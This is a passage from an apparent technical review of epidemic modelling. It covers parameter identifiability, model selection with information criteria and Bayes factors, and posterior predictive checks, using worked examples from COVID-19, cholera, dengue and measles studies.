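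This is good evidence against estimating R0 by least squares from case counts alone, but it doesn't prove that case counts never contain enough information. A likelihood suited to counts would give the tail more weight. The SIR model may also be wrong for this wave, since the logarithmic plot shows cases growing at a rate of 0.25 per day early on, compared with 0.17 in both fits. Few doctors would accept an average infectious period of 25.6 days for Omicron. With a period of five days, the fitted growth rate implies an R0 of about 1.9.

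Shayak and colleagues also prove that an SIR epidemic with any R0 above 1 can match an outbreak's total size, average date and spread over time. Those three numbers leave out the shape of the epidemic curve, which contains the information about R0.

### How the stage of the outbreak matters

Even without noise, data from before an epidemic's peak may not determine a model's parameters. Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, simulated a noise-free SEIR epidemic and tried to recover its three rates from 1,000 different starting guesses. They could not recover them with data from days 0 to 50, before the peak, but with data from days 50 to 100, more than 95% of the attempts came within 0.1% of the true values. Before the peak, a modeller has to know two of the three rates from other sources to estimate the third. Melikechi,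 Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, analyse the same early-stage problem for the SIR model with noisy data.

Some quantities can be learned earlier in an outbreak than others. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much more probable, on average, the data make each quantity's true value. In their main simulation, the true growth rate was over 25 times as probable after five days as before the data. By the peak, its true height and date were over 20 times as probable. R0 and the outbreak's final size took much longer to learn, and the transmission rate was the hardest. Learning after the peak was slower than in the experiment by Sauer and colleagues, probably because the data were noisy and the number of susceptible people was unknown.

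How long after the peak data must be collected depends on how scattered they are. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (Hossain and Alam, 2026) studies an SIR model with an extra parameter, the fractional order, which lets past infections affect the current rates. The simulated epidemic peaked on day 95. The table shows how often a statistical test rejected wrong values of the order.

| Data up to day | Poisson counts | Counts with extra scatter |
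|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0–5% | 0% |
| 80 | 0–2% | 0% |
| 100 | 95–100% | 0–2% |
| 120 | 100% | 10–98% |

The extra scatter corresponds to k = 0.1 in the negative binomial model of reporting. Estimates of k for Ebola in Guinea and Liberia were more than twice that, so real data can be less informative than the right-hand column suggests.

An excellent early fit can therefore give little guidance about the peak. In one simulated data set, Hossain and Alam fitted the first 60 days almost equally well with three values of the order. The fits predicted peaks of 21,806, 25,517 and 38,147 cases a day, while the true peak was 29,070.

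### What other data add

A serological survey, or antibody survey, estimates how many people have ever had the infection. Adding one survey to the reports from a simulated epidemic made Pant and colleagues' estimates of β and the reporting fraction much more precise, even with 40% noise in the reports and 10% in the survey. Their estimates of γ and the effective reproduction number hardly changed, because the reports already determined them. They estimated that testing 1,000 people in a population of one million would cost about $69,000.

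In the example where half the population might already be immune, an antibody survey is more informative before the epidemic than after it. If immunity always leaves detectable antibodies, a survey before the epidemic would find them in either 0% or 50% of people, and a survey afterwards would find them in either 80% or 90%. With a perfect test, a sample of 1,000 people is enough to distinguish 80% from 90%. But if the test detects only 89% of people with antibodies and the modeller ignores this, 90% looks like 80%. Pant and colleagues cite sensitivities of 85% to 95% for COVID-19 tests.

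A survey is also least informative early in an outbreak, when officials most need help. After three weeks, about 1.6% of the city's population would have caught the infection in outbreak A and 0.7% in outbreak B. Testing 1,000 people would then give about 16 true positives in A or 7 in B, and a test with 99% specificity would add about 10 false positives. Pant and colleagues recommend their sample size only when true prevalence exceeds 2%, and they tested their method only on complete epidemics.

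Death counts help to estimate the reporting fraction if the infection fatality rate, the share of infections that end in death, is known. Suppose a city has 10,000 reported cases and 500 deaths. With a fatality rate of 1%, there were 50,000 infections and the reporting fraction was 20%. With a rate of 0.5%, there were 100,000 infections and the reporting fraction was 10%. If the modeller has to estimate the fatality rate from the same city's cases and deaths, the death data add an unknown as well as information.

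Wastewater data alone cannot determine the number of infections, because the amount of virus shed per infection is uncertain. They can still show when the reporting fraction changes, since they don't depend on who gets tested. If reported cases double while the concentration of virus stays flat, wider testing is a likely explanation, although infections could also have doubled while people shed half as much virus.

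In general, several types of data determine more parameters than a single type does, as Dankwa and colleagues found when they compared 26 combinations of models and data, but the gain can be small. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (Kao and Eisenberg, 2018) fitted a model with six unknown parameters to the 2010 dengue epidemic in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. All six were structurally identifiable, but their profiles were nearly flat. Adding noise-free simulated daily counts of larvae, adult mosquitoes and infected mosquitoes barely changed the profile of the mosquito-to-human transmission rate. The whole model became identifiable only when four of the six parameters were fixed. Measuring mosquito lifespan in the laboratory may therefore be more useful than collecting another season of trap counts.

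### Models that the data cannot separate

Asaduzzaman (2026), in *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation*, states that if two sets of parameters give the same probability to every possible set of observations, no procedure that uses only those observations can distinguish them. The same is true of two models that give the same probabilities, even if their hidden processes are entirely different. Their likelihoods are equal whatever the data, so a modeller who initially considers one model three times as plausible as the other must still do so after seeing any amount of data of the same kind.

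Immunity and behaviour can be confused in this way. Suppose reports in a city of one million have just peaked, people are infectious for five days on average, and R0 is 2 under normal contacts.

| | Immunity model | Behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 50% |
| Infections so far | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports so far | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Still susceptible | 50% | 90% |
| Contacts, compared with normal | 100% | 56% |
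| Effective reproduction number | 1 | 1 |

In the immunity model, the epidemic slows because half the population has had the infection. In the behaviour model, only 10% have had it, and the epidemic slows because people meet less often. If contacts fell at the right pace, the two models predict the same number of reports for every day so far. If the reports also vary around those numbers in the same way under both models, no analysis of the reports can show which model is right. An antibody survey could, because it would estimate how many people have been infected.

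The difference matters as soon as people resume normal contacts. In the immunity model, nothing changes and reports keep falling. In the behaviour model, the effective reproduction number jumps to 1.8 and reports double about every four days.

Flexible models make this problem worse. Hossain and Alam prove that if the transmission rate can take any value each day, a modeller can choose the removal rate and the initial number of infectious people almost freely and still reproduce the reports exactly. To learn anything about these quantities, the modeller has to restrict how transmission may change, and the estimates then depend on that restriction. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026) fits data from New York City with a model that includes both transmission and people's response to the epidemic. The posterior shows a trade-off between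 the two, and letting the transmission rate differ between waves makes it stronger.

### The same forecast, different advice

Next week's reports depend only on the growth rate and the current level, which are the same for outbreaks A and B, so their forecasts are equally good. An intervention changes β or γ separately, so its effect depends on their individual values, which the reports do not determine.

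Suppose officials close schools and workplaces and cut transmission by 45%. In outbreak A, the growth rate becomes 0.275 − 0.3 = −0.025 per day, and reports halve in four weeks. In outbreak B, it becomes 0.22 − 0.2 = 0.02 per day, and reports rise by 75% over the same period. But if officials instead isolate infectious people at an extra rate of 0.25 per day, the growth rate falls to −0.05 per day in both outbreaks.

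Even a reliable estimate of R0 may not determine how well a control measure will work. Kao and Eisenberg took two sets of parameters that fitted the dengue epidemic almost equally well, with R0 values of 1.30 and 1.33. They then simulated a campaign that removed 10% of mosquito larvae every day. The epidemic barely shrank with one set of parameters and died out early with the other.

The explanation is probably the rate at which larvae die or mature without the campaign. This rate was 4.18 per day in the originally fitted set and 0.15 in the alternative. The campaign adds 0.10 per day, which barely changes the higher rate but increases the lower one by two-thirds. At a rate of 4.18, larvae would spend less than six hours in the water on average, which an entomologist could check without data on dengue cases.

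## Choosing between models with information criteria and Bayes factors

Surveillance data cannot separate two models that give every possible set of reports the same probability. Most rival models differ in these probabilities, so a modeller needs to measure how strongly the data support one over the other. Adding a parameter never worsens a model's best fit, so a closer fit alone is not enough to prefer a model. Information criteria add a penalty for flexibility. Bayes factors compare each model's fit averaged over its prior, which penalises flexibility indirectly. Both methods are harder to use when some infections are hidden.

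### AIC and BIC

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = −2 log L + 2p,

where L is the model's highest likelihood and p is the number of parameters fitted to the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty of p log n instead of 2p, where n is the number of observations. For small data sets, many modellers use AICc, which adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to AIC. Lower is better for all three.

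Suppose a modeller has 30 weekly counts and wants to know whether transmission changed when schools closed.

| | Constant transmission | Transmission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 4 |
| Highest log-likelihood | −120.0 | −118.6 |
| AIC | 246.0 | 245.2 |
| AICc | 246.9 | 246.8 |
| BIC | 250.2 | 250.8 |

AIC favours a change in transmission, BIC favours constant transmission, and the two models are almost tied on AICc. The results differ partly because the criteria estimate different quantities. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict a second data set from the same process, on the scale of the log score. BIC approximates the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over a prior on its parameters. With enough data, BIC selects the model that generated the data, if that model is among the candidates.

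Epidemic time series don't fit the theory behind AIC or BIC well. The second data set in AIC's definition would be a rerun of the same epidemic in the same town, which can't be observed. AIC also assumes that the data determine every parameter. Early in an outbreak, reports may determine only two of a model's four parameters, so a penalty for four is too high. BIC's penalty depends on the sample size n, and it isn't clear what n should be. If the 30 weekly counts contain 10,000 reports, the penalty per parameter is 3.4 when n is the number of weeks and 9.2 when it is the number of reports. O'Neill and Kypraios (2014), in *Bayesian model choice via mixture distributions with application to epidemics*, remark that neither BIC nor the deviance information criterion seems natural for data so far from independent.

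The penalty for extra parameters is especially important when the time series is short. In *Model selection and parameter identification analysis in epidemiological models*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AICc to choose among COVID-19 models with one or two variants, based on three weeks of British data. With 21 daily counts and eight parameters, the small-sample correction would add 12 points to the AIC.

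### WAIC and leave-future-out validation

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) uses the whole posterior instead of the single best fit:

WAIC = −2 Σ log E[p(yₜ | θ)] + 2 Σ Var[log p(yₜ | θ)],

where E and Var are the mean and variance over the posterior, and the sums run over the weeks. The second sum measures flexibility by how much the log-probability of each count varies across the posterior. A parameter that has no effect on the predicted counts therefore adds nothing to the penalty.

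WAIC treats the counts as independent once the parameters are known. In a stochastic epidemic they aren't, because a chance jump in infections one week carries over into the next. Also conditioning on the hidden infections may make the counts independent, but WAIC then estimates how well the model would predict a second set of reports on the same infections, as if another laboratory had tested the same patients.

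Leave-one-out validation, which predicts each week from all the others, has a similar weakness. If a hospital had 100 admissions in week 9 and 200 in week 11, almost any smooth model will put week 10 somewhere in between, whether or not it could have forecast the rise. Leave-future-out validation uses only the past. The modeller fits the model to the first L weeks, records the log-probability it gives to the next count, adds that week to the data and refits:

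LFO = Σ log p(yₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ), for t = L, …, T − 1.

Higher scores are better. The method does not assume independence, and it measures what a forecasting agency wants to know. However, with T = 30 and L = 10, it requires 20 fits and yields only 20 correlated scores, so a small difference between models may be due to chance.

### The many versions of DIC

The deviance information criterion (DIC) became popular because a modeller can calculate it from the output of an ordinary MCMC run:

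DIC = −4 E[log p(y | θ)] + 2 log p(y | θ̃),

where θ̃ is a single estimate of the parameters, such as the posterior mean. The effective number of parameters is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at θ̃ and its posterior average. If these are −120 and −121.5, the model has three effective parameters and its DIC is 246, the same as the AIC of the constant-transmission model above. If the posterior is far from normal, different choices of θ̃ can give quite different answers.

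When infections are hidden, p(y | θ) is usually too hard to calculate. With data augmentation, the modeller has samples of the hidden infections x as well, and can replace the likelihood in several ways. Gibson and colleagues discuss three versions that epidemic modellers have used. Each has the form

−4 E[log f(θ)] + 2 E[log f(θ̂)],

with averages over the posterior for the parameters and the hidden infections.

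| Version | Likelihood f | Data behind the estimate θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| DIC4 | p(y, x ∣ θ), reports and infections together | Reports and infections |
| DIC6 | p(y, x ∣ θ), reports and infections together | Reports only |
| DIC8 | p(y ∣ x, θ), reports given the infections | Reports and infections |

Gibson and colleagues interpret each version of the DIC by imagining an observer who can see the hidden infections. For DIC4, the observer uses all the available information. For DIC6, the observer ignores the infections when estimating the parameters, which seems less rational. For DIC8, the observer judges only how well the infections explain the reports.

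DIC8 can therefore favour a poor transmission model. Suppose weekly reports fluctuate because testing is irregular. In one model, infections fluctuate with the reports, so the reports are very probable given the infections. In another, infections change smoothly and the fluctuations come from testing. DIC8 may favour the first model even if its own transmission equations make such fluctuations in infections highly improbable, whereas DIC4 accounts for that improbability. In a study of giant hogweed, an invasive plant, spreading through the United Kingdom, DIC4 and DIC8 could rank the models differently. Gibson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, concede that DIC8 was arguably not the best choice, because the question was how the plant spreads, not how surveyors detect it.

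### Bayes factors as a forecasting contest

The evidence for a model M, also called its marginal likelihood, is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over its prior:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) π(θ | M) dθ.

The Bayes factor for model 1 over model 2 is B₁₂ = p(y | M₁)/p(y | M₂). Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. Many statisticians treat a factor of 10 as strong evidence.

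A joint probability is a product of conditional ones, so the evidence is also a record of forecasts:

log p(y | M) = log p(y₁ | M) + log p(y₂ | y₁, M) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1), M).

Each term is the log-probability that the model assigns to the next count, given the earlier counts. If the log score is defined as a penalty, the log Bayes factor for model 1 over model 2 is therefore model 2's total one-step-ahead log score minus model 1's.

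Suppose the hospital that admitted 10 influenza patients one week and 9 the next admits 8 in the third week. Counts are Poisson, as before. Under the flat model, the expected count stays the same from week to week. The flexible model gives equal prior probability to no change and to 50% weekly growth.

| Admissions | Probability, flat | Probability, flexible | Log score, flat | Log score, flexible |
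|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| 8 | 0.132 | 0.112 | 2.03 | 2.19 |
| Total | | | 4.11 | 4.73 |

The log Bayes factor is 0.62, so the data favour the flat model by 1.9 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the first forecast, which the flexible model made from its prior alone. By the second forecast, most of its weight was already on flat admissions.

Leave-future-out validation adds up the same terms but drops the first L. This makes it less sensitive to the prior, because the early forecasts depend on the prior most. Parameters that matter only later are an exception. If schools close in week 15, for example, the first forecast after the closure still depends on the prior for the closure's effect.

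### How a vague prior favours the simpler model

Let b be the change in the logarithm of the transmission rate after schools close. The simpler model sets b = 0, and the larger one gives b a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Suppose the data give an estimate of −0.30 with a standard error s of 0.10, and the likelihood is approximately normal. With z = −3, the estimate divided by its standard error, the Bayes factor for the simpler model is

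B = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−½z² × τ²/(τ² + s²)).

As τ grows, the exponential settles at 0.011 while the square root keeps rising.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Bayes factor favours | Posterior mean of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A change, 15 to 1 | −0.29 |
| 1 | A change, 8.6 to 1 | −0.30 |
| 10 | No change, 1.1 to 1 | −0.30 |
| 100 | No change, 11 to 1 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | No change, 111 to 1 | −0.30 |

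In every row, a modeller who fitted only the larger model would conclude that transmission fell by about a quarter. Yet with a wide enough prior, the Bayes factor can favour the simpler model by any amount. The wide priors are far from neutral. With τ = 100, the prior puts 92% of its probability on transmission rising or falling by a factor of more than 22,000, and these implausible predictions lower the larger model's marginal likelihood.

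Pooley and Marion (2018), in *Bayesian model evidence as a practical alternative to deviance information criterion*, derive the same behaviour for a model with ten parameters. As the prior widens, the model's evidence falls towards zero, while its DIC approaches a fixed value. This stability is an advantage of DIC in regular problems without hidden data.

### Computing the evidence

The integral over the prior also has to cover every hidden infection history. One approach is to estimate the posterior odds directly with reversible-jump MCMC, which can jump between models as well as add and delete infections within one. At each step the algorithm may propose switching to the other model with suitable new parameters. It accepts or rejects the switch by a rule that makes the long-run share of time spent in each model match that model's posterior probability. If the models have equal prior probability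 and the chain spends 90% of its time in model 1, the Bayes factor in favor of model 1 is 9.

O'Neill and Kypraios note that designing good jumps often takes trial and error. A jump from an SIR to an SEIR model, for instance, must generate a plausible time at which each person became infectious. The chain may also visit the weaker model too rarely for a reliable estimate. Modellers can then give that model a higher prior probability and correct for it afterwards. O'Neill and Kypraios tested a related method on an artificial problem with a true Bayes factor of 50. Three runs of a million steps gave estimates of 41, 88 and 547. With a prior that favoured the weaker model, the estimates were 50.3, 50.3 and 50.7.

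Sometimes the chain never visits a model, even when the prior odds strongly favour it. *Epidemiological analysis of the Eyam plague outbreak of 1665–1666* tests whether plague in an English village passed from person to person. The chain never entered the model without person-to-person transmission, even with prior odds of ten billion to one in that model's favour. A chain can also fail to visit a model because it gets stuck, so the researchers simulated data from the smaller model and checked that the method chose it.

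Power posteriors avoid jumps by calculating the evidence for each model separately. The modeller raises the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1:

pₜ(θ, x) ∝ p(y, x | θ)ᵗ × π(θ).

At t = 0 the data have no influence, and at t = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Apart from a constant that cancels when both models have the same hidden data,

log p(y) = ∫₀¹ Eₜ[log p(y, x | θ)] dt,

where Eₜ is the average over the distribution with power t. The computer runs MCMC at a series of powers and adds up the area under the curve. Alharthi, Kypraios and O'Neill (2018), in *Bayes Factors for Partially Observed Stochastic Epidemic Models*, use the powers (j/r)⁵ for j = 0, 1, …, r. With r = 20, about half the powers are below 0.03, where the curve is steepest. Too few powers can reverse the answer. In one of their tests with vague priors, r = 10 gave a log Bayes factor of 4.6 for the wrong model, while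 r = 20 or more gave about 10 for the right one.

Importance sampling is more direct. The modeller draws parameters from a distribution fitted to the posterior, multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each draw, divides by the density of the fitted distribution, and averages the results. Touloupou describes this approach in *Bayesian Model Selection For Partially Observed Epidemic Models*. It still needs a way to deal with the hidden infections.

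Pooley and Marion compared the model evidence, estimated by steppingstone sampling (a method closely related to power posteriors), with four versions of DIC. They simulated one epidemic in 50 individuals from each of four models (SI, SEI, SIR and SEIR), with repeated diagnostic tests that missed 20% of infections. The evidence identified the true model all four times. Every version of DIC chose a wrong model at least once, and none was much faster to compute. Four data sets are a small sample, and Pooley and Marion acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair to DIC, which is designed to select models that predict well rather than to identify the true model.

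### Infectious periods from removal times

Alharthi and colleagues asked whether data can show how infectious periods vary between people. Under the ordinary SIR model, the periods follow an exponential distribution, so many are very short and a few are very long. A gamma distribution with shape α above 1 makes them more alike. If all infection and removal times are known, n people were infectious for periods d₁, …, dₙ, and the priors for the removal rates are identical and very vague, the Bayes factor for the exponential model is

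B = [Γ(n) Γ(α)ⁿ / Γ(αn)] × (Σdⱼ)^(n(α−1)) / ∏ dⱼ^(α−1),

where Γ is the gamma function. Take three people and α = 2. If each was infectious for four days, B is 0.45, which slightly favours the gamma model. If the periods were one, two and nine days, B is 1.6, which slightly favours the exponential.

With complete data from a population of 30, the Bayes factor correctly favoured the exponential model in 65% to 92% of simulated epidemics, depending on α and the transmission rate. It was least accurate when α was 2, because the exponential and gamma distributions are then most alike. When the gamma model was true, the Bayes factor favoured it in 85% to 99% of epidemics.

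The results were much less stable when only removal times were available. Alharthi and colleagues simulated one data set from each model and used exponential priors with the same mean for all rates. The gamma model had α = 10.

| True infectious period | Prior mean of the rates | Log Bayes factor for exponential | DIC6 favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 22.5 | Exponential |
| Exponential | 10 | 10.0 | Gamma |
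| Exponential | 100 | 9.3 | Gamma |
| Gamma | 1 | 14.5 | Exponential |
| Gamma | 10 | −0.03 | Gamma |
| Gamma | 100 | −0.9 | Gamma |

DIC6 selected the exponential model under the narrowest prior and the gamma model under the two vaguer ones, regardless of which model had generated the data. The Bayes factor did better, but when the data came from the gamma model, it favored the exponential model by two million to one under the narrowest prior, and favored the gamma model by only 2.4 to 1 under the vaguest.

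The rates γ and δ had the same prior, with a mean of 1, but this implied very different priors for the average infectious period. That average is 1/γ in the exponential model and 10/δ in the gamma model, and its true value was 1. The prior probability that it was 1 or less was 37% in the exponential model but only 1 in 22,000 in the gamma model. A fairer comparison would give both models the same prior for the average infectious period by setting the prior mean to 1 for γ and 10 for δ.

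O'Neill and Kypraios got better results from removal times with a prior mean of 1. Over 100 simulated outbreaks with gamma-distributed infectious periods, the Bayes factor for the exponential model averaged 0.06, or 0.008 in the larger outbreaks alone. Their gamma distribution had α = 5 and a true rate of 5 instead of 10, so the prior conflicted with it less.

Different infection mechanisms were harder to tell apart. Alharthi and colleagues compared the standard model, in which new infections are proportional to the number of infectious people I, with one in which they are proportional to Iᵖ for some p below 0.5. The two rates are the same when only one person is infectious, so the difference is noticeable only if an outbreak grows quickly and many people are infectious at once. DIC6 chose correctly in all six of these tests, so its failure with infectious periods does not extend to every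 comparison.

### When vague priors are safe

Alharthi and colleagues conclude that vague priors are probably more appropriate for comparing infectious periods, but vague priors ruin the comparison in the school-closure example. Both findings are right. The two infectious-period models have the same number of rates, with the same priors, so widening those priors dilutes both models' predictions equally and the effects cancel. In the school-closure example, only one model includes the parameter b, so nothing offsets the dilution.

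A modeller can use vague priors on parameters that both models share, if the data determine them, but an extra parameter needs a prior based on real knowledge. Alharthi and colleagues' analysis of the smallpox outbreak in Abakaliki shows how much this can matter. They compared constant transmission with a rate that declines as e^(−bt). The evidence slightly favoured a decline, by 1.7 to 1 under one prior for the shared rates and 2.4 to 1 under a much vaguer one. Both comparisons used the same prior for b, exponential with a mean of 1 per day, although the estimate of b was close to zero. A prior mean of 0.1 would make values near zero almost ten times as probable. If the data restrict b to values well below 0.1, the odds for a decline would rise to roughly 15 or 20 to 1, which many statisticians would call strong evidence.

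### Households, classrooms and distance

Knock and O'Neill (2014) studied household epidemics for which only the final number of infections in each household is known. As Gibson and colleagues describe, the study compared three models: one with separate rates for household and community transmission, one with equal rates, and one without household transmission. As the priors for the rates became vaguer, the Bayes factor increasingly favoured the simpler model if at least one person had escaped infection. The Bayes factor also changed dramatically when one person, rather than nobody, escaped infection.

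To see why, suppose ten people are each exposed to a total infection pressure λ, and each escapes infection with probability e^(−λ). The prior for λ is exponential with a mean of 1,000. If all ten are infected, the evidence is almost 1, because nearly all the prior probability is on values of λ high enough to infect everyone. If one person escapes, the evidence is about 0.001, and each tenfold increase in the prior mean divides it by ten. In Knock and O'Neill's comparisons, DIC4 generally gave more stable rankings, though not for every model.

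The 1861 measles outbreak in the German village of Hagelloch provides much richer data, including each child's household, school class and dates of symptoms. All 188 susceptible children caught the disease. In *Statistical inference and model selection for the 1861 Hagelloch measles epidemic*, Neal and Roberts (2004) used reversible-jump MCMC to test whether households, classrooms and the distance between homes affected transmission. In the preprint of their paper, Alharthi and colleagues repeated the comparison with three sets of priors. They also compared a fixed infectious period of one day before symptoms with one estimated from the data. The table shows the range of log Bayes factors for including each effect, where positive values support inclusion.

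| Effect | One day before symptoms | Period estimated |
|---|---|---|
| First classroom | 28.6 to 33.5 | 56.8 to 89.8 |
| Second classroom | 1.9 to 6.7 | 12.7 to 20.9 |
| Household | 1.0 to 9.5 | −8.2 to 18.1 |
| Distance | −0.6 to 0.8 | −28.3 to −2.7 |

Only the first classroom has overwhelming support throughout. The evidence on household transmission ranges from very strong in favour to strong against. One reason may be that children in the same household are at distance zero from each other, so transmission that falls steeply with distance looks much like a household effect. Neal and Roberts had found the two effects hard to separate in simulated epidemics.

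The figure of −28.3 is hard to believe. The full model includes "no effect of distance" as a special case, so it can score worse only because its prior also covers values that fit worse. For a gap that large, at most about one part in two trillion of the prior could lie on distance effects that fit as well as no effect. Numerical error probably explains some of the widest ranges, because the calculation needs more powers when priors are vague.

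### When every candidate is wrong

All the Hagelloch models allowed children to infect others as soon as they caught measles, but the virus has a latent period of about 7 to 10 days. Alharthi and colleagues estimated a symptom-free infectious period of around seven days, probably because nothing else in the model could account for the slow pace of the outbreak. The Bayes factors in the table could not reveal this fault because every candidate model shared it.

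Posterior model probabilities add up to 100% over the candidates, so a model that nobody proposed gets no probability. More data can make the result look more certain without making it more correct. If two wrong models differ by 0.1 in their average weekly log score, the Bayes factor after 100 weeks is about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the better one, even though it may still forecast badly.

In *COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan demonstrates the limitations of publicly available case numbers*, Raimúndez, Dudkin and colleagues (2021) fitted Wuhan's official counts from January and February 2020 with an SEIR model that included deaths and assumed that every infectious person was reported. The fit was good, but the 99% credible intervals implied an average incubation period of between 23 and 258 days, whereas the World Health Organization estimated a median of five to six days.

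After adding clinical information as priors, they compared this model with three alternatives. Two included people without symptoms, and one of these let them recover without being reported. The third also allowed immunity to wane. All four models fitted reasonably well. AIC and BIC ranked the first three differently, and neither could rule out the one with waning immunity. The model with unreported recoveries also needed an implausibly large number of people to be immune at the start. Outside knowledge of the disease revealed these problems, which AIC and BIC could not detect because they only rank models.

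### Averaging instead of choosing

A modeller who can't choose with confidence can combine the models' predictions:

p(future | y) = Σ P(Mₖ | y) × p(future | y, Mₖ).

In the hospital example, equal prior probabilities and a Bayes factor of 1.9 give the flat model a weight of 65%. Choosing that model alone would ignore the 35% chance that the flexible model is right. The chance of 15 or more admissions next week is 1.7% under the flat model and 3.2% under the flexible model, so the weighted average is 2.2%.

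The weights in Bayesian model averaging depend on the same priors as the Bayes factor, so a vague prior on an extra parameter can leave a good model with almost no weight. With a long series, one model usually gets nearly all the weight, even if every model is wrong. Stacking instead chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score in leave-future-out validation. It can keep two models that err in opposite directions, which makes it more suitable when no candidate is true. However, a single epidemic may provide too few forecasts to estimate the weights well.

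Averaging is also better suited to forecasts than to decisions about control measures. For instance, outbreaks A and B produce the same early reports, but with the same school and workplace closures, reports would halve within four weeks in A and rise by 75% in B. If the two models have equal weights, the average prediction is a rise of about 12%, which neither model predicts, so officials would learn more from seeing the two predictions separately.

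## Testing whether a single model fits

Bayes factors and information criteria only rank the candidate models. Even the best one may be inadequate, so a modeller has to test it on its own. Most start by plotting the fitted curve over the data, but this is a weak test because a good match is easy to achieve with epidemic data.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Suppose a district reports 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 cases in nine successive weeks. A model that predicts 27.8 cases every week misses the epidemic's rise and fall. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, is 0. The same model has an R-squared of 0.95 for the running totals, because both the real and the predicted totals rise every week and reach 250.

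A high R-squared can be misleading for weekly counts too. If admissions rise by 10 a week from 10 to 200 and then fall back at the same pace, predicting each week's count by repeating the previous week's gives an R-squared of 0.97. Neighbouring weeks have similar counts, so any smooth curve that rises and falls at about the right time passes close to dozens of points. A small average error can be misleading in the same way, as the two very different SIR fits to New York's Omicron wave showed.

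The pattern of the errors is more informative than their size. A curve that is slightly too low for ten weeks and then slightly too high for ten weeks probably has the wrong shape. But in a stochastic epidemic, an early chance event shifts everything after it, so even a correct model produces some long runs of errors in one direction. The modeller therefore needs a way to tell how much misfit to expect from a correct model.

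### Comparing the likelihood with a simple benchmark

One way to test a model's fit is to compare its likelihood with that of a simple statistical model fitted to the same data. *Informing policy via dynamic models* (Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for three models that expert teams had built to advise on cholera vaccination in Haiti. Those teams, and a fourth with an agent-based model, had concluded that eliminating cholera would take an extensive nationwide vaccination campaign. But Haiti then had no confirmed cases from February 2019 to September 2022, without such a campaign.

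The benchmark predicts each week's count from the previous one. The count follows a negative binomial distribution with mean

μₙ = α + βyₙ₋₁

and variance μₙ + μₙ²/φ, where α, β and φ are fitted to the data. It contains no susceptible people, bacteria or rainfall. For models that cover Haiti's ten departments separately, each department gets its own benchmark. The table shows the AIC values, where lower is better.

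| Model | Original fit | New fit | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, stochastic | 6,102 | 5,486 | 5,585 |
| By department, deterministic | 58,747 | 43,927 | 36,961 |
| By department, stochastic, with rainfall | 67,723 | 34,734 | 35,945 |

All three original fits did worse than the benchmark, although their simulations looked like the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rainfall model, because its team had fitted it only to data from March 2014 onwards. Even on those data, Wheeler and colleagues raised its log-likelihood from −9,721 to −7,220.

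Much of the original shortfall came from the fitting rather than the equations. The national model improved mainly because the new parameter search used more computation. The original team fitted an approximate version of the rainfall model that treated the departments separately, because no algorithm available at the time could fit them jointly. A modeller should therefore rule out a poor search before attributing a low likelihood to the model.

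Even after refitting, the deterministic model fit the data much worse than its benchmark did. It also gave an estimate of 140 billion years for how long immunity to cholera lasts. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that such long immunity made up for control measures missing from the model, because it made the number of susceptible people fall steadily. They don't take the estimate as evidence that immunity is permanent.

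A mechanistic model need not beat every statistical benchmark, because a statistical model is built only to fit the data. Fitting much worse than the benchmark suggests that the mechanistic model misses something substantial, but beating it doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. The refitted national model includes a gradual fall in transmission, estimated at 7.3% over the epidemic. Better hygiene, changed behaviour or a declining reporting fraction could explain this estimate, though Wheeler and colleagues cite evidence that reporting held steady or improved.

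Independent evidence can strengthen the case for a mechanism. For example, the national model's estimated seasonal transmission follows Haiti's rainfall, even though the model used no rainfall data. There is more reason for caution about the rainfall model, which beat its benchmark overall but only matched it in the departments with the most cholera.

These comparisons take little effort, yet Wheeler and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with dynamic models of the epidemic and found that none included a non-mechanistic benchmark.

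### Posterior predictive checks

A benchmark shows that a model fits badly but may not show why. A posterior predictive check tests one feature of the data at a time, in four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new epidemic with those values, including the reports it would produce.
3. Calculate a summary T of the simulated reports, such as the largest weekly count.
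4. Repeat this hundreds of times and compare the results with the same summary of the real reports.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations with a larger summary than the real one:

p = Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y),

where y is the real data and y_rep a simulated replacement. For whole-number summaries, modellers often count ties fully or by half. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the real data would be unusual under the fitted model.

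Suppose a district reports weekly counts of 5, 7, 6, 4, 8, 5, 16 and 9 cases, and a modeller fits a Poisson model with a constant mean. The average count is 7.5. The largest count is 16 or more in about 6% of simulated eight-week periods, so the evidence against a constant mean looks modest.

However, the modeller used the week with 16 cases both to fit the model and to test it. Including that week raised the fitted mean, which made 16 cases look less surprising. If the modeller fits the mean only to the other seven weeks, which average 6.3 cases, the p-value falls below 2%.

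Using the same data to fit and check a model makes posterior predictive checks conservative. Ordinary p-values from a correct model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around the middle. A value of 0.06 is therefore stronger evidence of misfit than an ordinary p-value of 0.06 would be, and a value of 0.3 is only weak evidence that the model fits.

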